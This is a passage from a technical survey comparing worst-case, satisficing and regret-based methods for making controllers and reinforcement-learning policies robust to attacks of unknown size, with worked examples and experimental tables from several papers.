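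A minimum-fragility network could therefore be like the third design in the example above, which worst-case optimisation would not choose for any budget. Theorem 1 can't rule this out, but the two methods may still agree on a particular network. Kurtz and van Parys also prove a weaker result that doesn't need convexity. If attacks have a maximum size and the worst-case cost varies continuously with attack size, no rival can have a strictly lower worst-case cost than a minimum-fragility design at every attack size. Such a rival's cost curve would lie entirely below the original line, so a flatter line could be drawn above it.

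These results all apply to exact solutions, but training a network usually finds only an approximate one. Two training methods with matching targets and budgets can therefore produce different policies even when the maximum-radius proof applies.

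## Choosing an attack size or a target when the attacker's strength is unknown

A designer has to start from either a target or a budget, even where both lead to the same controller, and the budget is usually harder to know. Hardware sets some limits on attacks, since a motor can't exceed its maximum torque and an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. But these limits are often too wide to serve as a budget, because they allow attacks that no controller could withstand.

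If no controller meets the target on an unattacked machine, the designer learns before any attack that the target is too ambitious, whereas no laboratory test shows whether the attack size ε is right. This test doesn't catch every bad target, though, because one that is easy to meet without an attack may be impossible to meet against the real attacker.

### Learning while an attacker interferes

Saday and colleagues tested both approaches on a bandit problem, in which a learner tries one setting at a time and sees only that setting's result. An unknown function f gives each setting x (a way of tuning a controller, for example) a score, and higher scores are better. In each round the learner picks a setting, and an attacker shifts it by at most ε_t, a budget that the learner doesn't know and that may change between rounds. The learner then sees the shifted setting and its score, with random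 noise added to the score.

A strong attacker can prevent the learner from ever finding the best setting. For example, if there are only two settings, with scores of 0 and 1, and the attacker moves every choice to the worse one, the learner gets no information about the better one. A target is still useful against a strong attacker, because the learner only has to find a setting that is good enough and hard to spoil.

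Assuming that the learner sees the shifted setting is optimistic, because an intruder who alters stored parameters would normally hide the change. The learner would then attribute the score to the wrong setting.

The learner models f with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives every setting a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near settings the learner has observed and large elsewhere. Two bounds follow:

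upper(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), lower(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x).

With a suitable β, the true score lies between them for every setting in every round, with high probability.

AdveRS-1 is the minimum-fragility algorithm. For each setting x whose upper bound reaches the target, it computes

max over x′ ≠ x: (τ − upper(x′)) / d(x, x′),

which is the steepest shortfall that an attacker could cause by moving x to some other setting x′. It then picks the setting with the lowest value. AdveRS-2 is the maximum-radius algorithm. It measures how far each setting is from the nearest one whose upper bound misses the target, and picks the setting with the greatest distance.

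Both algorithms use the upper bound to make the learner try settings with little data. If the results are poor, the upper bound falls and the learner moves on. Using the lower bound instead gives a cautious estimate of the radius, within which the target is almost certainly met. The designer can also use these estimates to correct a bad target. If even the radius from the upper bound is tiny, the target is probably too ambitious. Saday and colleagues suggest that a designer with a flexible target could reset τ in each round to just below the highest lower bound, so that at least one setting almost certainly meets it.

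### What the learner can guarantee

Lenient regret adds up the shortfalls from the target over T rounds:

lenient regret = Σ max(0, τ − f(x_t)),

where x_t is the setting after the attack. A round that meets the target adds nothing, even if a better setting exists. Robust satisficing regret is more forgiving, because it also excuses the shortfall that the least fragile setting could suffer:

robust satisficing regret = Σ max(0, τ − κε_t − f(x_t)).

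Here κ is the lowest fragility of any setting. For AdveRS-1, Saday and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

lenient regret ≤ 4β_T √(Tγ_T) + B Σ ε_t,

robust satisficing regret ≤ 4β_T √(Tγ_T).

The term with the square root is the regret from having to learn f. It depends on γ_T, the most information that T observations can give about f. For very smooth functions this term grows roughly as √T, so its average per round tends to zero, and it is called sublinear. The other term, B Σ ε_t, is the regret due to the attacks, where B limits how steeply f can change. If the attacker's budget ε_t is the same in every round, this term grows in proportion to T, and the average shortfall per round need not shrink however many rounds are played.

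No algorithm can remove the attack term in general. Suppose the settings are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, and the target is 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can keep every score at or below 0.9, which makes the lenient regret at least 10 after 100 rounds, even for a learner who knows both f and the budget.

The problem in this example is that the target leaves no slack. If the target were 0.8, the setting x = 1 would meet it against any attack of up to 0.2. For such cases, AdveRS-2 guarantees a lenient regret of at most 4β_T √(Tγ_T), with no attack term, provided the attacker's budget never exceeds the largest radius of any setting. The learner can run AdveRS-2 without knowing the attacker's budget, but then can't tell whether this guarantee applies. Still, the condition is hard to avoid, because an attacker with a larger budget can push every setting below the target.

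Saday and colleagues also describe a family of methods between the two forms. It minimises κ subject to

f(x + δ) ≥ τ − [κ · d(x, x + δ)]^p for every δ.

With p = 1 this is minimum fragility. If κ is 1, the permitted loss is 0.5 for an attack of size 0.5 and 2 for an attack of size 2. With p = 2 and the same κ, the permitted losses are 0.25 and 4, so the guarantee is tighter for small attacks and looser for large ones. As p grows without limit, the choice approaches the maximum-radius design, because κ equals the largest value of (shortfall)^(1/p) / distance, and any positive shortfall raised to the power 1/p tends to 1. Only the distance to the nearest failure matters in that limit. A designer who thinks large attacks are unlikely can choose a high p, but that is another judgement about the attacker.

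### Results with right and wrong radii

The experiments compared the AdveRS algorithms with StableOpt, a worst-case algorithm that assumes a radius r and looks for the setting whose worst score within that radius is best. In the main test, on an artificial function with a target of −10, the attacker's budget was 0.5. Saday and colleagues gave StableOpt a radius of half, one or four times the true budget, and averaged the results over 100 runs. AdveRS-2 met the target consistently and had sublinear lenient regret. StableOpt did badly with either wrong radius, and its regret grew linearly. AdveRS-1 sometimes missed the target but still did better than StableOpt with a wrong radius.

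When f is known, any r between the attacker's real budget and ε* is safe, where ε* is the largest radius at which some setting still meets the target. For any r up to ε*, at least one setting meets the target throughout that radius, so the setting with the highest worst-case score must meet it too. If r is also at least as large as the real budget, the attacker can't push the score below the target. Here ε* lay between 0.5 and 1.5, so a radius of 2 was too large. A radius of 0.25 carried no guarantee because it was smaller than the real budget. The maximum-radius method in effect sets r to ε*, the largest safe value, and needs only the target to find it.

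When the budget was 1.5, no setting could meet the target of −10, and every method had linear regret. The form with p = 2 lost the least.

Another test varied both numbers on the same function, with random shifts from a normal distribution instead of deliberate attacks. The table shows average lenient regret, where lower is better.

| Method | Target −30 | Target −20 | Target −10 | Target 0 | Target 10 |
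|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdveRS-1's criterion | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.36 | 4.36 | 12.81 |
| AdveRS-2's criterion | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.99 | 3.14 |
| Worst-case, radius 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 2.22 | 3.25 |
| Worst-case, radius 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 5.69 | 15.68 |
| Worst-case, radius 1.52 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.59 | 8.24 | 18.24 |
| Worst-case, radius 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.01 | 6.75 | 15.75 | 25.72 |

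The maximum-radius criterion did best in every column, while the best radius for the worst-case method fell from 1.52 to 0.10 as the target rose. Minimum fragility was much less reliable at high targets, where a worst-case design with a small radius easily beat it. The comparison favours satisficing in one respect, because lenient regret measures shortfall from the target and only the satisficing methods are given the target. The table also doesn't show what happens when a designer aims for −10 but the job requires 0, which is the equivalent of choosing a wrong radius in the worst-case method.

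The worst-case method, StableOpt, had its best result in the insulin test, which used a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The learner chose a dose of up to 15 units knowing how much carbohydrate a patient planned to eat, but the patient then ate a different amount. The error was random, with a standard deviation equivalent to about two slices of bread. StableOpt outperformed every other method when its radius equalled that standard deviation, but both satisficing algorithms beat it when the radius was three times too large or three times too small. No method had sublinear regret.

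A clinician can choose a blood-sugar target more easily than a radius, as Saday and colleagues argue, but a clinic could also estimate the radius by comparing what patients say they will eat with what they actually eat. No such records exist for attacks that haven't happened yet, so the case for starting from a target is stronger in security than in this medical example.

One experiment comes closer to a parameter attack on a controller. The learner tuned a linear quadratic regulator for a pendulum on a cart by choosing four exponents that set its weights, and the attacker then shifted those exponents. A shift of 1 changes a weight tenfold. The paper gives the attacker's budget as both 2 and 2.5, and either is large because the exponents range over only 4 or 5 units. Over 250 rounds, AdveRS-2 had lower regret than StableOpt, even when StableOpt was given the exact budget. Perhaps a good-enough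 setting was quicker to find than the best worst-case one. The attacker changed the exponents used to compute the controller's gain, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an attacker who rewrites the gain itself.

The proofs measure attack size using a distance derived from the Gaussian process model, but the experiments use ordinary straight-line distance. The bounds therefore don't strictly apply to the experiments, which are separate evidence for the algorithms.

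### Setting a radius or a target from data

When the uncertainty comes from a limited sample, the uncertainty set can be a ball of probability distributions around the empirical distribution, with a radius based on the sample size. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derive a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. This radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/max(2, d)), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of uncertain quantities. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

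In practice this radius makes decisions too cautious, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise designers to tune it by testing on held-out data or by resampling. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a smaller radius, of order 1/√n, is enough for structured cases such as linear models.

These statistical methods for choosing a radius don't measure how strong an attacker is. Most of their guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as data accumulate, because the sample becomes more like the true distribution. But an attacker's reach doesn't shrink when the designer collects more data. Held-back data don't help the designer estimate that reach either, unless they include attacks.

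Li gives the corresponding theory for minimum-fragility satisficing. Let m be the lowest average loss that any decision achieves on the data. The designer sets the target a fraction a above it, so τ = (1 + a)m. Then, with a chosen probability,

m − L·r ≤ lowest possible true loss ≤ true loss of the satisficing decision ≤ τ + κ·r.

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the uncertain quantities, and the distance between the sample and the true distribution is unlikely to exceed r. For example, with m = 10, a = 20%, L = 2, κ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the true loss of the satisficing decision lies between 9 and 12.75. Li also proves that κ is never larger than L, so a designer can compute a rougher interval without solving the satisficing problem. The comparable guarantee for worst-case optimisation gives only an upper limit on the lowest possible loss, and computing it requires solving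 the minimax problem.

In this theory, the radius r appears only in the guarantee, though it still shrinks slowly when there are many uncertain quantities. A designer who gets r wrong therefore states the wrong interval, whereas in worst-case design the same error may also lead to the wrong decision.

The same formula, with an extra term that grows with the shift, covers a shift in the distribution after the data were collected. In the example, an attacker who moves the true distribution by a further distance of 1 raises the upper limit by 1.5, to 14.25. The designer can state this increase in advance for each attack size without predicting which size will occur.

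Somebody still has to choose the fraction a, although the experiments described earlier suggest that this is easier than tuning a radius. Ramachandra also cites a comparison across whole families of solutions, in which the satisficing solutions did better than the worst-case ones. Careful tuning therefore probably doesn't fully explain satisficing's good results.

### Leaving out attacks that no policy could survive

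When the attacker's budget is unknown, worst-case designers start with a large uncertainty set and remove the cases that no policy could handle. If even one such case stayed in the set, every policy would look equally bad.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call their version FARR. It deals with the parameters of the controlled system, ω, such as the friction of a robot's joints. A value of ω is feasible if some policy, trained for that value, can achieve a return of at least λ. During training, an adversary picks values of ω to reduce the policy's return, but pays a heavy penalty for an infeasible one:

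adversary's result = C if the best achievable return at ω is below λ, and R(π, ω) otherwise.

The adversary wants a low result and C is large, so it learns to avoid hopeless cases.

Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. One cabinet is easy to reach, one is harder, and one is locked. The robot loses points if it tries and fails. In the ordinary worst-case game, the adversary often puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns to avoid trying even when the bowl is within reach. When the adversary is penalised for using the locked cabinet, it uses the other two, and the robot learns to try every time.

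FARR keeps a collection of policies and a collection of adversaries. It repeatedly computes the best mixture of each against the other, then adds a newly trained policy and a newly trained adversary. In a grid world and three simulated physical tasks, its policies had higher worst-case returns over the feasible values than policies from ordinary worst-case training, domain randomisation or regret-based training. Lanier and colleagues chose tasks for which they could compute the feasible set, so the results don't show how well FARR works when nobody can check feasibility.

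FARR uses a target, the return λ that the designer names in advance, to decide which attacks belong in the uncertainty set, and then optimises for the worst of them. This is a sensible compromise if hopeless conditions won't occur in use. But an attacker has every reason to create them, and a policy that has never trained on them may do more damage than necessary when they arise.

Feasibility is also a poor criterion for choosing which attacks on the controller's own parameters to consider. In the one-number system, a designer who knew that an attacker would add 1 to the stored gain could store −1.79 instead of −0.79, and the loop would still run with a gain of −0.79. Storing 0.21 would cancel a shift of −1 in the same way. Each attack is therefore feasible by FARR's definition, but no single stored gain works against both.

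Even for the controlled system, deciding which values of ω are feasible takes a lot of computing, because FARR trains a policy for each value it needs to judge. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) points out that this training may fail on a difficult but solvable value, which FARR then wrongly treats as infeasible. The paper studies a simpler requirement, that the system must never enter an unsafe state, and looks for the largest set of parameter values for which one policy can always meet it.

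Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, uses the fact that one safe run of a deterministic system proves that a parameter value is feasible. An unsafe run doesn't prove the value infeasible, because a better policy might have succeeded. The method therefore keeps a record of every value that has ever been safe and trains a classifier on a mixture of this record and recent runs. Suppose the two sources contribute equally at some value that was once safe, and the current policy succeeds there only 20% of the time. An ideal classifier would give that value a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, instead of the 0.2 it would get from recent runs alone. An infeasible value never produces a safe run, so its ideal score is zero.

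Training then draws parameter values from three sources: the original range, values that the classifier still labels infeasible, and feasible values on which the current policy does badly. In one simulation, a hopping robot had to recover at a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot had mastered the flat ground, the method devoted about a third of its training runs to the gap, and the robot eventually learned to stay safe there.

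Across the tests, which included driving and aircraft simulators, the method covered over 50% more of the difficult conditions than the best earlier method. It also had the highest overall safety rate, beating FARR among others. The true feasible sets may be larger than those used in the tests, because So and colleagues counted a condition as feasible only if at least one of the methods had made it safe. Removing the search through apparently infeasible values greatly reduced coverage, and removing the practice on weak spots made training unstable.

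These results matter less for attacks than one might expect from the coverage figures, because a policy that is safe for 99% of parameter values still fails if an attacker can choose from the other 1%. Maximising the size of the safe set treats all values alike, whereas maximising the radius accounts for how easily an attacker can reach a failure. The formal problem also gives the policy the parameter values, but a robot would first have to detect that an intruder had secretly changed its friction. The results also cover only deterministic systems, and with random disturbances a single safe run may be due to chance.

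### Comparing a design with the best one for every attack size

Kurtz and van Parys propose a way to avoid choosing a single budget. Besides proving that satisficing often reduces to worst-case optimisation, they introduce a criterion called adversarial regret. With W(θ, ε) as the worst cost of a design for attacks up to size ε, and W*(ε) as the lowest that any design achieves, the adversarial regret is

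A(θ, ε) = W(θ, ε) − W*(ε),

which is the extra cost of having used θ instead of the design made for exactly that attack size. Their method, Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization or GARO, finds the design with the smallest α such that

A(θ, ε) ≤ α · φ(ε) for every ε in a chosen range.

The function φ sets how much extra cost is acceptable at each attack size. The design stays within a fixed amount α of the best possible cost when φ = 1, and within a fixed percentage of it when φ = W*.

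Ordinary regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares a design with the best response to the parameter values that occur. It can be a poor way to choose a design that may be attacked. Kurtz and van Parys give the example of placing a delivery hub when the locations of future customers are uncertain. The hub that minimises the maximum ordinary regret has a higher worst-case cost at every attack size than the hub chosen with no protection. Ordinary regret also counts savings missed when the parameters turn out to be favourable. An attacker won't choose favourable parameters, and adversarial regret leaves those savings out.

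For the one-number system, suppose the designer knows only that the attacker can shift the gain by something between 0 and 0.8.

| Gain K | How the designer chose it | Cost with no attack | Worst cost, shifts up to 0.5 | Worst cost, shifts up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | Best possible at each size | 1.95 | 3.12 | 8.12 |
| −0.909 | Worst-case, budget 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.12 | Unlimited |
| −1.068 | Worst-case, budget 0.8 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 8.12 |
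| −1.053 | GARO, percentage version | 2.16 | 3.90 | 10.3 |

The GARO gain's cost is never more than 27% above the best possible cost, and no other gain has a lower maximum. For the gain designed for a budget of 0.8, the maximum is 30%. The improvement is small, and many designers would prefer −1.068 because it avoids the higher cost under the largest attacks. The 27% figure is still useful because it is the smallest maximum excess that any gain can guarantee when the attack size is unknown.

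The result still depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If the designer allows for every budget below 1, only a gain of −1.2 keeps the loop stable throughout, and its worst cost can be up to 71% above the best possible. With GARO, the designer guesses the largest plausible budget instead of a single budget. A large α then indicates that no single controller performs well across the whole range.

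In some estimation problems, there is a known limit on how much the error can grow because the attacker's strength is unknown, but no such limit holds for decisions in general. When somebody has corrupted an unknown fraction of a data set, an analyst can estimate an average with an older method by the statistician Oleg Lepskii. Its error is within about a factor of two of the bound available to an analyst who knows the fraction. Kurtz and van Parys show that their percentage version includes this method as a special case.

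They tested GARO on the same 50-item selection problem they had used to compare targets and budgets. With normally distributed costs, most versions of GARO gave better combinations of average and worst cost than the other methods. Satisficing came close but was sensitive to the target. GARO's guarantees were also tighter than those of both rival methods at nearly all the distances where test data fell. With heavy-tailed costs, where a few values are extremely large, the results depended on φ. Versions that allowed more regret at large distances had low average costs but worse extreme costs than most of the other methods. A designer who uses GARO therefore still has to tune φ. The test data were also drawn at random rather than chosen by an attacker.

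The problem is easy to solve when the worst-case cost rises linearly with attack size and φ is concave, because the designer then needs to check only the smallest and largest attacks. Otherwise, the designer solves a separate worst-case problem for each of many attack sizes. Kurtz and van Parys used 100 sizes, and their program took about six seconds on the normally distributed data, compared with roughly a second or less for the others.

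For a neural network policy, each of those sizes would need its own max-min training run, and such training often produces a mediocre policy. The estimate of W*(ε) would then be too high, making the policy under test seem closer to the best possible than it is.

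## What worst-case protection costs when attacks are weak or absent

Critics of worst-case design say that it gives up too much performance, since a controller may run for years without an attack. The loss can have three causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Some loss comes from the criterion itself, because the design that does best under the worst attack is rarely also the best when there is no attack. A designer can also lose performance by assuming stronger attacks than will ever occur, or by using a training method that fails to find the best worst-case policy.

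### The price in linear control

In linear control, designers can compute the best worst-case controller exactly, without any training, so any loss comes from the criterion or the assumed budget. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, study the loop

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) + δ(t),

where w is random noise and δ is a disturbance that an attacker adds after seeing everything up to that step. The attacker's average power, meaning the average squared size of δ, can be at most ε. The cost is the usual weighted sum of squared states and actions, averaged over time. Without δ this is the ordinary linear quadratic regulator, and without w it is an H-infinity problem.

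To solve it, Lee and colleagues replace the limit on the attacker with a charge of γ² per unit of attack power, as in the H-infinity game. The best controller is then

K = −(S + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA, with M = P + P(γ²I − P)⁻¹P,

where S holds the weights on the actions and xᵀPx is the part of the game's value that depends on the starting state x. A larger γ again means less protection, and a search over γ finds the value at which the attacker's best response uses exactly the power ε.

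The formulas are easy to apply to the one-number system, with noise of power 1.

| Attack power assumed | Gain K | Cost with no attack | Worst cost at that power | Worst cost with the nominal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.79 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | −0.90 | 1.99 | 4.70 | 4.82 |
| 1 | −0.96 | 2.04 | 8.65 | 9.35 |
| 4 | −1.03 | 2.13 | 20.2 | 24.3 |

Protection against an attacker as powerful as the noise raises the cost by about 5% when there is no attack and lowers it by about 7% when there is one. It lowers the average cost if such attacks are under way more than about 12% of the time. For an attacker with four times the power, this threshold falls to 4%.

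A small change from the nominal gain gives some worst-case protection and barely raises the unattacked cost. The unattacked cost rises in proportion to the square of the change, while the worst-case cost at first falls in direct proportion to it. Each further step of the same size therefore raises the unattacked cost by more than the last.

Lee and colleagues also bound the rise for systems of any size. Leaving out constants and some other properties of the system, it lies between

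σ²η² / γ⁴ and σ² / (νγ⁴),

where σ² is the noise power. The number ν measures how easily the actions can move the state in the direction that is hardest to control. The number η measures how far disturbances can push the state under the ordinary controller. The upper bound applies only when γ is large enough. Doubling γ divides both bounds by about 16, and in the one-number system, going from 3.3 to 6.6 cuts the rise from 0.7% to 0.04%. The trade-off is mild when the actions can steer every part of the system well, and severe when disturbances can easily push it around.

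They checked this on a system with a position and a velocity, where actions change only the velocity and a number ρ sets how strongly velocity affects position. At ρ = 0.3, a controller has little influence on the position, and the ordinary and robust controllers differed greatly in cost. The gap shrank steadily as ρ rose to 1.2.

In a simulation of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed, the robust controller did nearly as well as the ordinary one under purely random noise. It performed best of the four controllers tested when there was an attacker, and also when the noise had a slowly changing average, so protection against an attacker also helped with a disturbance that wasn't malicious.

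These results are about added disturbances, and their bounds don't carry over to an attacker who shifts a stored gain. That shift also adds a disturbance, but one that grows with the state and can make the loop unstable. In the one-number system, the performance loss from protection is still moderate, at 25% for the gain that tolerates the largest shift. The loss could be much larger in a system that is harder to steer.

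### Learning cautiously and acting cautiously

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examines which part of an earlier defence against false observations makes a policy robust. The defence builds on Q-learning, in which an agent learns a value Q(s, a), the return it can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. An ordinary agent is greedy, meaning it takes the action with the highest value in the state it observes. The defended agent instead tracks every state it could really be in, given the attack budget and its past actions, and takes the action whose lowest value across those states is highest.

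Suppose an agent observes cell 1 but could be in cell 2. Going left is worth 8 in cell 1 and −10 in cell 2, while going right is worth 5 in cell 1 and 4 in cell 2. The greedy agent goes left, and the cautious agent goes right because its worst outcome there is 4 rather than −10.

The original defence uses this minimum both to choose actions and to update Q. Venkatesh and colleagues built a variant, PB-GT, that gathers experience with the cautious rule but updates Q in the ordinary way. They then ran each learned Q with both the greedy and the cautious rules.

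The simplest task was a five-by-five grid with gold worth 10 points, a bomb worth −10 and a penalty of one point per step. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The table shows average returns over 500 training runs, and the last column gives each agent's worst result across 22 conditions: 21 trained attackers and no attacker.

| How the agent learned Q | How it chose actions | No attack | Worst result |
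|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Cautious | Cautious | −687 | −744 |
| Cautious | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from the cautious choice of actions. With the cautiously learned Q, switching from the greedy to the cautious rule improved the worst result in 90% of runs. Learning cautiously helped less, improving the worst result in 65% of runs among agents that acted cautiously. Agents trained under attack with ordinary updates were about as robust as those trained with ordinary Q-learning.

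The cautious rule greatly reduced performance when there was no attacker. About 70% of the fully cautious agent's episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps without reaching the gold or the bomb. In 268 of the 500 runs, its worst result came without an attack. The agent had learned how to reach the gold, because choosing greedily with the same Q gave a median return of 7. But the cautious rule had to allow for false observations, so the agent considered an average of 3.6 possible cells. On such a small grid, some of those cells were often next to the bomb, so the agent avoided moves that were safe.

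The loss was much smaller in a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift the reported position by up to half a step. Without an attack, the fully cautious agent averaged 3.7 and the ordinary one 4.1. When the attacker searched for the most harmful false position, they averaged 2.0 and −20.8. Learning cautiously brought no measurable benefit here. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, both agents reached the maximum return of 500 without an attack. Under a search attack, the cautious agent averaged 459 and the ordinary one 300, but in a smaller test, doubling the attacker's budget made the cautious agent fail too.

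Acting cautiously also made each decision take between 2.3 and 34 times as long as an ordinary one, because the agent has to search the set before every action. These results come from attacks that changed observations. They are weak evidence about attacks that rewrite the stored values of Q, because the cautious rule would then take its minimum over false numbers.

### Returns across many methods

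*RobustRLlib* reports that robust methods outscored standard ones by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest changes in conditions and 5.1 under the strongest. Scores run from roughly 0 for a random policy to 100 for a good one. The benchmark's main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions, most of them changes to physical parameters such as gravity, body shape or motor strength. If worst-case methods were simply too cautious, their lead should instead be smallest when conditions are close to normal.

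The shrinking lead fits the idea that protection weakens outside the assumed range. One of the best methods, a form of domain randomisation, trained walking robots with physical parameters between 90% and 110% of normal. This range matches the mildest test level, while the strongest goes to 60% and 140%.

The "robust" methods in these figures include some that train on random variations and never look for the worst case. The averages cover only altered conditions, so they don't show how much performance robust methods give up when nothing has changed. Part of the robust methods' lead comes from better underlying algorithms. Compared with their own base algorithms, the two groups of methods that learn by interacting with the environment gained 5.5 and 6.6 points, while the scores of methods that learn from fixed data changed by between −0.1 and +3.8 points. ATLA, one family of robust methods,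 trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for its base algorithm, which may explain some of its gain.

Some losses also do not show up in returns. In a test where a robot arm opens a drawer under altered conditions, domain randomisation and a method designed for safety both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. The arm stayed within its joint strain limit in 84% of episodes with the safety method and in none with domain randomisation.

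### Switching between policies

A designer can avoid always giving up performance for protection by keeping several policies and switching between them. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, PROTECTED, which trains a small set of policies in advance and, in use, shifts towards whichever earns the highest returns against the current attacker.

The collection should contain only policies that are not dominated. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose policy A has a return of 10 without an attack and 2 under a strong one, and policy B has 7 and 6. A third policy with 8 and 3.5 beats each of them in one condition, but choosing A or B with equal probability gives 8.5 and 4 on average, so the third policy is dominated. PROTECTED builds its collection one policy at a time. Each new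 policy is trained together with an attacker, and both are trained to maximise the new policy's lead over the best existing one. The attacker therefore learns attacks that the existing collection handles badly, which may be weak or strong.

In use, PROTECTED draws one policy at random for each episode and raises the chances of those that do well. Liu and colleagues measure the result by regret, the total shortfall from the single policy that would have been best over all T episodes. With n policies, and episodes of H steps that each earn between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode relative to the best policy in the collection is at most

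2H √(n log n / T).

For five policies and 800 episodes, the worst case is an average loss of 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments, PROTECTED adapted faster than in this worst case and reliably found the best of its five policies within 800 episodes.

Liu and colleagues prove that no efficient guarantee of this kind exists if the comparison is with every possible policy. They also construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any collection of fewer than 2^H policies, where H is the number of steps, falls well short against some attacker. For ten steps, that means at least 1,024 policies are needed. On the simulated robots, three policies were enough to beat the older methods.

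The table shows average returns without an attack and under PA-AD, the strongest attack they used. It falsifies observations.

| Robot | ATLA: no attack / attack | WocaR: no attack / attack | PROTECTED: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,616 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
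| Ant | 5,359 / 220 | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED had the highest returns in every column, although WocaR did slightly better on HalfCheetah under another attack. When the attack switched on and off, PROTECTED had a higher average return on the Ant robot than the fixed policies. It took about twice as long to train as the older methods.

The attacked returns are probably too high for all three methods, since the much wider search in the Advis tests pushed WocaR's return on HalfCheetah below zero. Adaptation also requires the robot to survive while the system learns which policy to use. A simulated robot can fall for hundreds of episodes, but a real one may break the first time. An attacker who can write to the memory that holds one policy may be able to change all five.

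### Attacks that leave part of the reward

Another remedy changes the attacks used in training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the same attack can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. A robot in an open field can recover from losing almost all of its sensor data for a moment, but on a narrow bridge it would fall. A fixed attack strength is then too weak for the field or too strong for the bridge. FARR, described earlier, leaves out whole parameter settings that no policy could handle. Schott and colleagues instead adjust the attack at each state and action so that

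best return under attack ≥ worst + α (nominal − worst),

where "nominal" is the best return without an attack and "worst" is the best return under the strongest attack in the uncertainty set. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.3, the attack must leave a return of at least 44 within reach.

The method effectively maximises a weighted average of nominal and worst-case returns rather than the worst case alone, and α sets how much the nominal return counts. When attacks reach this limit, a safer action replaces a riskier one only if it improves the worst case by more than α / (1 − α) times what it loses without an attack. Suppose a detour around the bridge lowers the nominal return by 10 points. The policy takes the detour if it improves the worst case by more than about 4.3 points when α = 0.3, or more than 15 points when α = 0.6.

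In a small grid world with a large uncertainty set, the standard robust method produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the policy reached the goal. The set can still be too large for this method, because if the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, every action has the same worst case, which gives no basis for choosing a safer route.

Nobody can compute the best returns in this formula for neural networks, so Schott and colleagues estimate them from a slowly updated copy of the current policy. A second network predicts that copy's return for each state and attack strength. The method finds the largest of 40 strengths at which the predicted return still meets the requirement, then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit.

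Schott and colleagues trained policies on HalfCheetah with false observations, using three training runs per setting. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well only near that strength. Policies trained at strengths drawn evenly at random did well over a wider range. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than either approach at every attack strength tested, and also without an attack. This result is encouraging but comes from a single simulated robot. Schott and colleagues have not yet tested attacks on a robot's dynamics, which would be closer to parameter attacks.

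### Choosing among equally robust policies

Worst-case protection sometimes need not lower returns in milder conditions, because several policies have the same worst-case return and some do better when conditions are milder. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* proposes choosing, among the policies with the best worst-case return, one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every transition model in the uncertainty set and better under at least one.

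The paper gives an example with two states, where only the second gives a reward. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so neither action reaches the second state and every policy has a return of zero. A standard algorithm may therefore choose either action. But the action with probability 2ξ is better whenever ξ is above 0. With ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the other action.

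Such a policy always exists when the uncertainty is separate for each state, and finding it takes only slightly more computing than the usual robust algorithm. It keeps the best worst-case return, so the designer gives up no protection. But this only helps when several policies tie for the best worst-case return. If one policy's worst-case return is even slightly higher than the rest, the method selects it, however badly it performs without an attack.

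The rule is also too permissive for attacks on a controller's own gain. In the one-number system with the safety stop, all gains tie when the attacker can shift them by 1. Even a gain of 0, which means no control, passes, because a shift of −0.79 would turn it into the nominal controller and no other gain does as well under that shift. A designer would need a further rule, such as choosing the lowest unattacked cost, to exclude a gain of 0.

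### Telling the causes apart

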